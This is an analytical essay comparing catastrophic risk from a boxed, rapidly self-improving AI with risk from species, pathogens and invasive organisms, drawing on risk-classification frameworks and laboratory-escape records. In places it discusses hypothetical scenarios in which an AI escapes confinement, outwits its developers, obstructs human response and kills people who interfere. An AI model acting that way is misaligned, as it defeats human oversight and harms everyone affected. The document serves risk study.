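# Catastrophic risk from a confined, rapidly self-improving AI compared with risk from biological species

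## The two hazards being compared

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk fear an artificial intelligence that improves itself very quickly while still confined to one machine or laboratory. They think the outside world would notice little until the system had become far more capable than the people in charge of it, and by then nobody could regain control of it. Both those who hold this fear and those who doubt it draw comparisons with living things, including the rise of humans over the other great apes, the toads and fungi that devastate wildlife on continents where people have carried them, and the viruses that kill people by the million.

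The comparison is spread across several literatures. AI theorists have compared the rise of such an AI to the rise of humans and debated the parallel at length. Other parts of the comparison require applying scholars' general criteria for catastrophes to both an AI and a species.

### From Good's argument to the brain in a basement

The idea of a machine that surpasses its makers is almost as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, goes back to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, described the mechanism of self-improvement in 1959 and gave it its classic form in a 1965 paper, which some bibliographies date to 1966.

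In a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning.

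The argument has no timetable. Each round of improvement might take a week or a decade, and improvements might get harder to find faster than the designer gets better at finding them. Later writers therefore use several terms where Good had one. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI does the research that makes itself or its successor more capable, and the gain speeds up the next round. An intelligence explosion happens if each round of gains comes faster than the last and carries the AI far beyond human ability. The end point is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, too little time for society to respond.

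Recursive self-improvement can happen without a fast takeoff, as when a loop speeds up research only a little each year. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a sharp takeoff could also happen without recursive self-improvement, because very little research might separate an AI that seems irrelevant from a superintelligent one.

The usual picture of this hazard comes from a 2011 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, published with their earlier exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for it. A small team of programmers finds some deep new insights and adds them to what other scientists have published. After a while in the basement, the team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. In the *Partial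 Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky calculates that a computer doing what a brain does a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, so the explosion might be over quickly by human clocks.

The "box" in this picture can mean two things. In the sense that matters for safety, a boxed AI is one that its developers confine to a limited set of computers, with restricted channels to the outside world. The basement of 2011 mostly meant a project that works alone and keeps its results to itself. A secret project can still leave its AI connected to the internet, and a well-known company can run an AI under tight restrictions. Both meanings matter here because the hazard requires the AI to grow inside its confinement. The first raises doubts about whether the confinement would hold, and the second about whether an AI could grow so much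 inside it.

Hanson pressed the second doubt, arguing that the scenario requires the AI in the basement to end up "outcompeting the entire rest of the world", while innovation rarely comes from one isolated place. He cited Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's process was not recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the brains using them.

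Hanson gave the scenario a small chance and thought somebody ought to work on it. He was more worried about a version in which a laboratory learns to scan and model a human brain when computing is already cheap. Almost-correct models would be useless, but the first correct one would work as well as a person, and its owner could run many fast copies at once. He considered that combination relatively unlikely.

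Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yudkowsky meant a program that rewrites its own code, but in current usage the "self" is more often a company whose AI helps build the next AI. The literal version exists on a tiny scale. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities, who gave a mid-sized model access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model had no internet connection and could test each edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This was self-modification in confinement, but it was not recursive, because every session started again from the original weights and no gain carried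 over to the next. The newspaper found no independent replication.

### How far AI builds AI in late 2026

AI laboratories now hand a growing share of their research to their own systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute calls this AI R&D automation. It notes that "recursive self-improvement" often refers to full automation, with no human intervention needed, which is a stricter use of the term than the one above.

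The most detailed outside study so far is an eleven-week review of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in about two, and that AI caused most of the acceleration, with human researchers still in control. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that on METR's reading AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that the pace could by default accelerate further.

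Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the work shortly before its public share offering. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

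In its safety documentation of November 2026, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and says it is the first model with that rating that it has released outside the company. The blogger thezvi quotes these passages in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A doubling of pace within a year is fast for any industry but still much slower than a takeoff in weeks. It is also happening in large companies, some of which let outside evaluators in, rather than in a basement. The older picture does fit in one respect, because most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models whose abilities the public had no direct way to see.

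### Three kinds of dangerous species

"Risk from biological species" covers a more intelligent species that displaces others, an invasive species that spreads through a new region, and a pathogen or engineered microbe that attacks people directly. Evidence about one of these is often irrelevant to the others.

The rise of humans is the example that AI theorists cite most readily. When Hanson likened the basement project to a James Bond villain who invents everything alone on an island, Yudkowsky answered that history offered a real example, in which "one species beats out all the other species". He noted that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but do not outperform them in any branch of science. Extending this reasoning to AI is called the second species argument. Hanson replied that humans could not share their advantage with other species, which is a real difference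 if AI projects can copy one another. Whatever the example shows about competition, it has no bearing on whether a boxed AI would escape, because chimpanzees never confined the first humans.

An invasive species is one that people bring to a new region, where it establishes itself, spreads and does harm. Australian authorities released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles in the sugar cane. The toads did not control the beetles, but they spread across much of the north of the country, helped by rapid breeding and by a poison that many native predators could not tolerate. Intelligence played no part in their spread, which makes them a different case from early humans, who displaced less intelligent species. The closest comparison in computing, if there is one, is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which it can do without being intelligent.

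Pathogens harm people without outwitting them or competing with them for land or food. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. After vaccination campaigns eradicated the disease, two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept the known remaining stocks of the virus. These stocks are confined, as a boxed AI would be, but the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario gets more capable during its confinement and might also come to understand it, while a frozen virus does neither. A good record of storing the virus is therefore weak evidence that such an AI could be contained.

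The word "species" can change meaning even within a single conversation. In the same debate, Yudkowsky compared rival AI projects to species because each wrote its own code and borrowed little from the others, much as species share genes only among their own members. His comparison was about how innovations spread, and does not imply that the projects are dangerous or that one would drive the others extinct.

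### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, because the survivors could probably rebuild. An existential catastrophe could also happen without any deaths. If a superintelligence kept everyone alive and comfortable but permanently took every important decision out of human hands, humanity would have lost its long-term prospects.

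Both definitions count harm to humans, so a disaster such as a fungus wiping out dozens of frog species falls outside both unless it also harms people on a very large scale, for instance through their food. Evidence that invasive species cause extinctions therefore doesn't by itself show that they pose an existential risk, since the extinctions are those of other animals. In the most extreme AI scenario, as Byrnes summarizes it, humans and every other species go extinct soon after the takeoff.

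The comparison depends on three questions. Which criteria do scholars use to rank catastrophic hazards? How do a confined, self-improving AI and various dangerous species fare on those criteria? Is a sudden intelligence explosion a distinct kind of hazard, or an extreme case of a kind that scholars of catastrophe already know how to classify?

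## The criteria scholars use to compare catastrophic hazards

Scholars who rank catastrophic hazards have to compare asteroids with wars and viruses, so their criteria are general enough to apply to an AI or a biological species. One of their frameworks grades only the damage, while others trace how a hazard starts, how it spreads and where people could have stopped it.

### Grading the damage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies risks on a grid of scope and severity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grid with its definitions. Scope runs from personal (one person) through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin people's quality of life, and a crushing harm kills people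 or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

On this grid, cane toads are a local and endurable harm to the people of northern Australia. Smallpox was crushing for the people it killed and trans-generational in scope over the centuries, but vaccination ended it before it could become pan-generational. A superintelligence or an engineered plague that killed everyone would belong in the existential corner. The grid doesn't classify hazards by cause, so two hazards in the same cell can need different defences.

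Scholars also disagree about where "catastrophic" begins. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. A famine that killed five million people in one country would meet Chin's threshold but not Grey and Segerie's. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) lists several features, any one of which is enough to make a risk catastrophic. One is a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies together cannot control. This criterion suits a fast AI takeoff better than a death count does, because the fear is that people would lose control before many had died.

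### What fails and how the failure spreads

Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018, reprinted 2024), break a catastrophe into three components: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate the first two. In their asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, and the impact raises dust that spreads around the planet and blocks sunlight until the food system fails.

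For Avin and colleagues, a system is critical if a large enough disturbance to it could leave humanity much less able to survive as it now exists. They arrange these systems in levels, with the physical and chemical conditions for life at the bottom, then cells, organs and whole organisms, and ecosystems and human technology at the top. Each level depends on the ones below it.

Scholars sort the ways a failure can spread into global natural processes (such as winds and ocean currents), human-built networks (such as air travel and the internet), and replicators, which copy themselves. A replicator can be biological, like a bacterium, digital, like a computer worm, or cultural, like an ideology. These mechanisms often combine, as when an ocean current carries a virus that could infect several species of fish, or when air travel spreads a human pathogen.

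Prevention can fail because one person lacks skill, an institution has too few staff, or monitoring between countries is weak. Avin and colleagues compare a pandemic caused by governments neglecting veterinary surveillance with one caused by a laboratory accidentally releasing a pathogen. The two might damage the same systems and spread in the same way, but policymakers would need different measures to prevent them.

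The replicator category is useful for comparing AI with species because it includes both a computer worm and a toad, which spread by making copies of themselves. A boxed AI fits less well. Avin and colleagues chart eight scenarios, including a bioengineered pathogen, the collapse of an ecosystem and weaponised AI, but not an AI that improves itself. Their framework also does not cover growth that happens before any spread. A pathogen multiplies as it moves from host to host, whereas a boxed AI would become dangerous on one set of computers before any copy left them.

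### Three barriers to extinction

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg trace a hazard through three stages and ask why people did not stop it at each one. They deliberately ignore which system the hazard damages. In the origin stage, prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. In the scaling stage, the response fails and the catastrophe becomes global. In the endgame stage, resilience fails and nobody survives, or the survivors cannot recover.

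A hazard's origin is natural if no people are involved. If a small group sets it off, the risk is called unseen if they did not know of the danger, an accident if they foresaw the harm but did not intend it, and malicious if they intended it. If roughly a million or more people are involved, the same three cases are called latent, commons and conflict. Asbestos was a latent hazard because people used it widely before they learned that it damaged health.

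Scaling describes how the damage grows. A large risk, such as an asteroid strike, has global effects from the start. A leverage risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps, which usually gives people the most chances to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name three properties that can remove those chances: the hazard may obstruct cooperation, go unrecognised for a long time, or move too fast for anyone to act. The speed that counts as too fast depends on how quickly people can respond, so it can change with technology and institutions.

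In the endgame, a hazard that kills everyone directly must reach everyone. A ubiquity risk is everywhere, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere. A vector risk travels with people, and an agency risk comes from someone or something that deliberately seeks people out. Humanity can also die out indirectly if it loses a habitable environment (a habitat risk) or an ability it needs in the long run (a capability risk).

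The table applies these classes to three cases. Entries without an asterisk come from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, whose AI example is a system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They do not discuss confining an AI or invasive species, so the entries with an asterisk extend their definitions to those topics.

| Case | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
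|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed AI that explodes | Unseen; accident if its developers foresaw the danger* | Leverage, or a very fast cascade | Agency |
| Engineered pathogen | Malicious if terrorists release it; accident if it escapes from an experiment | Cascading | Vector |
| Invasive species | Unseen if a few people release it in ignorance of the harm*; latent or commons if it arrives through mass trade* | Cascading* | Usually none for humans*; habitat if it ruins food supplies* |

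Boxing an AI moves it from the class of unseen risks towards that of accidents, because people usually confine a system when they suspect that it might be dangerous. Its escape would resemble that of an engineered pathogen from an experiment despite safety precautions, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an accident. For unseen risks they recommend regular searches for new dangers and clear channels for warnings, and for accidents they suggest failsafe designs, insurance or switching to a safer technology. They also accept that people can suspect a danger and still be substantially unaware of it. Developers who boxed an AI out of routine caution, with no idea how the box might fail, would therefore still face something close to an unseen risk.

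The three cases differ most in the endgame column. A pathogen would have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples to kill everyone directly. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand seven hazards, including pandemics and large cyberattacks, finds that no place is resilient against all of them, but that geographic isolation and food self-sufficiency help against many. An AI trying to kill everyone could look up the locations of isolated islands. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that, more generally, a deliberate actor can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them.

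They also put the three stages into a formula. The probability *p* that a hazard causes human extinction in a given period is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. If each of these is one in ten, *p* is one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves *p*, whereas subtracting 0.1 from *c* lowers *p* by only 0.1 × *g* × *e*, which is a tiny amount if *g* and *e* are small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability people can halve most often. They add that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a small one.

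The formula shows how the three cases differ. For many invasive species, *c* is high if it counts serious local damage, because people keep moving species around, but *e* is close to zero. For an engineered pathogen, all three factors are open to dispute. On Yudkowsky's account of the intelligence explosion, *g* and *e* are both close to 1, so nearly all the useful spending would go on prevention. If an AI's growth were slow enough for outsiders to notice, *g* would be lower and preparing a response would be worth more. The disagreement over takeoff speed is therefore partly about which defences to fund.

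Because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities, they depend on how the hazard got past the previous barrier. An AI that escaped by outthinking competent developers would probably also be good at obstructing the response, but a virus's leak through a torn glove is no evidence of how easily it spreads between people.

### Dimensions of AI risk

Chin, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers AI risks only and describes each of them on seven dimensions:

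- Intent is whether anyone means the harm.
- Competency is whether an AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Entity is whether humans, AIs or both create the risk.
- Polarity is whether one agent or several are involved.
- Linearity is whether causes follow one another in a line or work through feedback loops and cascades.
- Reach is whether the harm stays with those taking part in the activity or spills over onto third parties.
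- Order is whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Two of the risks are sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, and an AI-assisted attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chin gives them the same value on five of the seven dimensions. They differ in intent, which is deliberate for the attack and variable for the takeover, and in entity, since humans carry out the attack and an AI carries out the takeover.

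That likeness depends on where Chin's account starts. Chin traces a causal pathway for each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the pathway starts after the intelligence explosion. The hazard is an AI that is already superintelligent, the event is that it makes bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The explosion is a feedback loop, which would count as non-linear under Chin's definition, but Chin classes the risk as linear. The reach dimension is also hard to apply, because Chin classes a weapon that kills huge numbers of bystanders as a harm that stays internal. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that each pathway represents only one scenario.

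The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin observes that arguments for such a takeover typically leave out the physical steps. The pathway still shows that the two hazards can overlap, since a rogue AI might use an engineered pathogen as a weapon. Counting both as separate risks would then count some deaths twice.

The seven dimensions don't include speed or reversibility, although Chin mentions that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers both when selecting risks. In Chin's scheme, gradual loss of control differs from sudden loss of control mainly because it involves many agents and non-linear causes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a similar contrast between decisive and accumulative risks. For a boxed AI, speed matters more than the number of agents, because the scenario depends on people having too little time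 to react.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

A 2022 United States law required an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and RAND, an American research organisation, carried one out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes by their worst consequences, their likelihood and the quality of the evidence. The comparison does not include invasive species.

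Willis and colleagues describe mostly indirect consequences of AI. It could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, and it could destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure. It could also disempower humans. They call the likelihood of a catastrophe deeply uncertain because it depends on many things, including human decisions about AI safety. They find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to support any estimate.

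For pandemics, they find strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. Unlike a self-improving AI, an engineered pathogen has natural relatives with a long historical record, though that record cannot establish how often someone will build or release such a pathogen.

Willis and colleagues also compare what people could do about each hazard. For pandemics, they list measures at every stage, including vaccination against the most likely threats, faster development of medical treatments and better public communication. For AI, they suggest developing safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and keeping the ability to roll a system back. They mark response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because it is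 uncertain how an AI catastrophe would unfold, which is a weaker claim than that recovery would be impossible. Avin and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim when they argue, in discussing emerging technologies, that conventional disaster response is inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance.

### Manheim's case against the biological analogy

All this work lists AI and pathogens together or measures them with the same instruments. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the comparison tends to mislead. He covers natural disease, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, but not invasive species.

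The first difference he identifies between pathogens and AI is the attack surface, a security term for all the places an attacker could strike. Pathogens attack bodies. Human bodies change little and have evolved defences over a very long time, and researchers understand those defences increasingly well. AI could also attack people through their bodies, but it could attack through computers, courts, governments, infrastructure and the economy as well. Few of these systems are known to be robust, and nobody designed them to withstand such an attack.

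One commenter objected that pathogens can also strike farms and ecosystems. Manheim answered that much the same logic applies to other hosts as to humans. Another commenter doubted that immunologists would call their own field well understood, since they often cannot predict how the body will react to a new vaccine without running trials. Manheim accepted this uncertainty but replied that immunologists have reliable, if expensive, ways of finding out, while AI developers cannot verify that a system is safe without deploying it. His disanalogy with AI survives these objections for pathogens but is much weaker for invasive species, which often do their worst damage among animals with no evolved defence against them. For example, Australian predators died from eating cane toads because they were unprepared for the toads' poison, and Manheim thinks human institutions are similarly unprepared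 for AI.

Manheim also compares efforts to mitigate the two risks. He puts spending on global health at tens of trillions of dollars a year, and governments have at times redirected much of it against pandemics. Decades of work have greatly reduced the rate of laboratory accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. He estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on managing AI risks, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The two budgets are hard to compare because the first covers all health care and the second covers only work on AI risk. He also considered most measures for dealing with dangerous AI still theoretical.

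The last difference Manheim identifies is in safety standards. Countries have mandatory rules for reporting disease to known bodies, and laboratory workers tend to follow safety procedures because an accident could infect them. In AI, Manheim found no clear duty to report incidents, no body to receive reports and many researchers who opposed safeguards altogether. Part of this is now out of date, since by September 2025 Chin could cite the European code of practice, which lists loss of control among its systemic risks, and company safety frameworks that require tests for dangerous capabilities. Manheim's point about personal safety holds up better, because a mistake with a model does not infect the engineer who makes it.

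A commenter who signs himself Steve thought it was meaningless to ask whether the analogies outweigh the disanalogies. He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different. They are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy but may have little in common in one about films. Similarly, a difference between AI and pathogens matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the comparison to make.

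Manheim replied that he was writing about careless comparisons, which people do make. He objects to saying that AI poses "uncontrollable risks like pathogens do", or that governments should regulate it as they regulate pathogens, because such claims leave out the specifics. He does not object to the claim that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early in such a process.

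The two positions are compatible if scholars compare hazards one criterion at a time. Willis and colleagues can ask how good the evidence is for both supervolcanoes and AI without suggesting that the two are alike. Manheim's disanalogies fit this approach well because each is a difference between AI and biological hazards on a particular criterion, such as how many targets people must defend. His argument does rule out applying a conclusion about one criterion to another. If an AI and a virus both grow exponentially, it doesn't follow that quarantine would work equally well on both.

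### Seven criteria for an AI and a species

The most useful criteria for comparing these two hazards are escape, speed, adaptation, intent, reach, reversibility and the strength of the evidence. No single framework includes them all.

Escape matters because all three hazards start out behind a barrier. For an invasive species, the barrier is an ocean or mountain range that people carry it across. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat escape only as one form of accident, so their scheme doesn't distinguish a barrier that fails through human carelessness from one that the confined hazard overcomes.

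A hazard's speed matters in relation to the time people need to notice it and act. A toad population that doubles every year and an AI that doubles its abilities every week both grow exponentially, but only the toad population grows slowly enough for a parliament to investigate before acting.

None of these frameworks has a separate category for adaptation. Organisms adapt through selection over generations, while the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would redesign itself on purpose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come closest with their agency class, whose members can change their plans in response to human plans. That class excludes a virus that evolves drug resistance, because the virus does so without planning.

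Intent should be assessed separately for the people who create a hazard and for the hazard itself. The creators of an engineered pathogen may want to kill people, but the pathogen itself has no intent. The developers of a boxed AI may mean well while the AI pursues an objective that requires getting rid of them. With most invasive species, neither the people who move them nor the animals intend a disaster. Chin adds that an AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to, provided it was competent enough to carry out plans that led to one.

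Reach here means how much of humanity a hazard can get to. This follows Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' endgame rather than Chin's question about third parties. Reversibility is whether people could undo the harm or recover from it. Grey and Segerie stress that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and install better safeguards afterwards. Because the extinction of a frog species is also irreversible, anyone using this criterion has to specify whose losses count.

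Strength of evidence, unlike the other six criteria, concerns what people know about a hazard rather than what the hazard does. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds that human extinction from threats outside human control is extremely unlikely, and that the data on these threats are comparatively robust. It finds far greater uncertainty about threats that people create, including nuclear war and pandemics, and considers it unclear whether these could plausibly cause extinction. Poor evidence makes a hazard neither more nor less likely. Biologists can check a claim about toads against ninety years of records from Queensland, while a claim about an intelligence explosion in a confined AI still rests mainly on argument and on what AI systems have done so far, which does not include such an explosion.

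## Confinement, escape and eradication

Microbiologists have kept dangerous microbes in laboratories since the nineteenth century, and border officials have searched ships for pests for nearly as long. Their records show how often living things get past a barrier and what usually happens next. AI has no comparable history, and the nearest evidence is a cluster of incidents in 2026 and about four decades of computer worms.

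### What keeps each hazard in

Microbiology laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4. At BSL-1, staff handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and can work at an open bench. BSL-2 covers microbes such as *Salmonella*. Staff restrict access to the room and use a ventilated cabinet for any task that could throw droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The ventilation draws air into the room so that a leak does not drift into the corridor. At BSL-4, the level for Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a closed cabinet. The laboratory filters its air and sterilises its waste before releasing either.

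*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011 and estimates that there were several thousand BSL-3 laboratories.

Border quarantine is a much looser barrier. Officials inspect cargo, hold live animals until they are clear of disease, and ban species they consider dangerous. Australia and New Zealand go further and keep out any new species until officials have assessed it. But inspectors can open only a fraction of arriving containers, and governments themselves sometimes let in harmful species, as Queensland did with cane toads.

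Confining a boxed AI is closer to confining a pathogen in a laboratory, since its developers choose the site and build the barrier. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels, which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. But a microbiologist usually knows which level a familiar pathogen needs before starting work, because doctors have studied the disease. AI developers have to build a model before they can test what it can do, and if the model improves itself, its abilities may change while they are working with it.

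A laboratory can also sterilise everything that leaves, because researchers need their measurements, not the live microbe. A boxed AI is useful only if people receive its answers, designs or code and act on them. Developers can review that output, but they have no equivalent of sterilisation that makes it safe whatever it contains. Review also gets harder as the AI gets further ahead of the reviewers.

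### The record of laboratory escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of journals, databases and media reports. It reports that 309 people caught an infection through laboratory work and eight of them died. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Half of the cases involved one type of *Salmonella*, many of them in an American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Only three cases involved pathogens in the highest risk group, which may reflect stricter rules or the small number of people who handle them.

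Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 accidental escapes, 12 of which got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. Most infected nobody. The largest exception was in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where a vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, so nearly all of these infections must have come directly from the factory's release. An escaped organism can therefore do great harm without establishing itself.

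The virus that causes SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing between August 2003 and April 2004. The Singapore and Taiwan escapes each infected one person. In Beijing, 747 people may have been exposed and 11 fell ill. The Taiwan infection occurred in a BSL-4 laboratory, which has the highest level of protection. Sources disagree about the level of the Beijing laboratory. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* places the infections in a BSL-3 laboratory, while *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists it as BSL-2.

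David Manheim, who rejects the analogy between biological risk and AI risk, compiled that second list with Gregory Lewis. It covers only pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards, and it includes deliberate releases. One of its 71 events became global, the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 1977 and 1978, which infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, through a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release. In 1979 workers at a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk removed a filter for cleaning, and a misunderstanding about the filter led to an anthrax leak that killed at least a hundred people.

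Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978. She worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory but seems never to have entered it, and nobody has established how the virus reached her.

Both lists are undercounts, because laboratories that report accidents risk blame and lost funding. Manheim and Lewis describe theirs as "at best a generously underestimated lower bound" on the historical rate in the United States. An earlier review of medical papers found only three of their 71 events. Manheim and Lewis also find the trend in the number of infections ambiguous, whereas Manheim, in his essay on the AI analogy, credits decades of work with greatly reducing the accident rate. Both can be true if there are now many more laboratories, each with fewer accidents.

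Mandatory reporting gives a better idea of what usually follows a breach. American laboratories filed 639 release reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on. In Canada, about 36 of the 1,058 people exposed in laboratories between 2016 and 2024 (3.4%) developed an infection (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*).

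Most breaches cause no harm, and a few cause nearly all of it. The share that become global is probably well below one in 71, because minor breaches such as needle pricks are easier to hide than a pandemic. But this low share depends on the pathogens involved, many of which spread poorly between people and do not spread any better after escaping.

### How many newcomers establish themselves

Ecologists have long used the tens rule, a rule of thumb that about 10% of introduced species establish lasting populations and about 10% of those become invasive (Jeschke, 2008, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*). By this rule, about 1 in 100 introduced species becomes invasive.

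Later data do not fit the tens rule well. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found a success rate of about 50% at each step. At that rate, 250 of every 1,000 introduced vertebrate species would become invasive, compared with the 10 that the rule predicts. Only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates had been introduced to the other, so Jeschke and Strayer concluded that invasions are best stopped before introduction. Jeschke's later worldwide analysis also found success rates well above 10% for mammals and birds, and Jeschke et al. (2012) placed the tens rule among the less well supported hypotheses in invasion biology.

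The rule began with small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested its second step on a far larger database, with 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. Those totals imply that about 31% of established plants become invasive if the 9,501 include the 2,924, or about 24% if they don't. A worldwide rate will tend to exceed the rate in any one country, because a plant that is harmless in ten countries and invasive in an eleventh still counts as invasive.

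The broadest assessment comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews evidence on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (2023) puts the number of established alien species at about 37,000, with roughly 200 more each year. There is evidence that more than 3,500 of them do harm, and IPBES estimates the cost at over $423 billion in 2019. The harmful share, just over 9%, is only limited support for the tens rule, because it ranges from 6% of alien plants to 22% of alien invertebrates and leaves out species whose effects nobody has studied. It also measures harm, while other tests of the rule measure spread.

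All these percentages are shares of species. A bird species that people released forty times before it bred counts as one success, so a species' success rate overstates the chance that a single release will work. A simple model gives the chance of success for each introduction.

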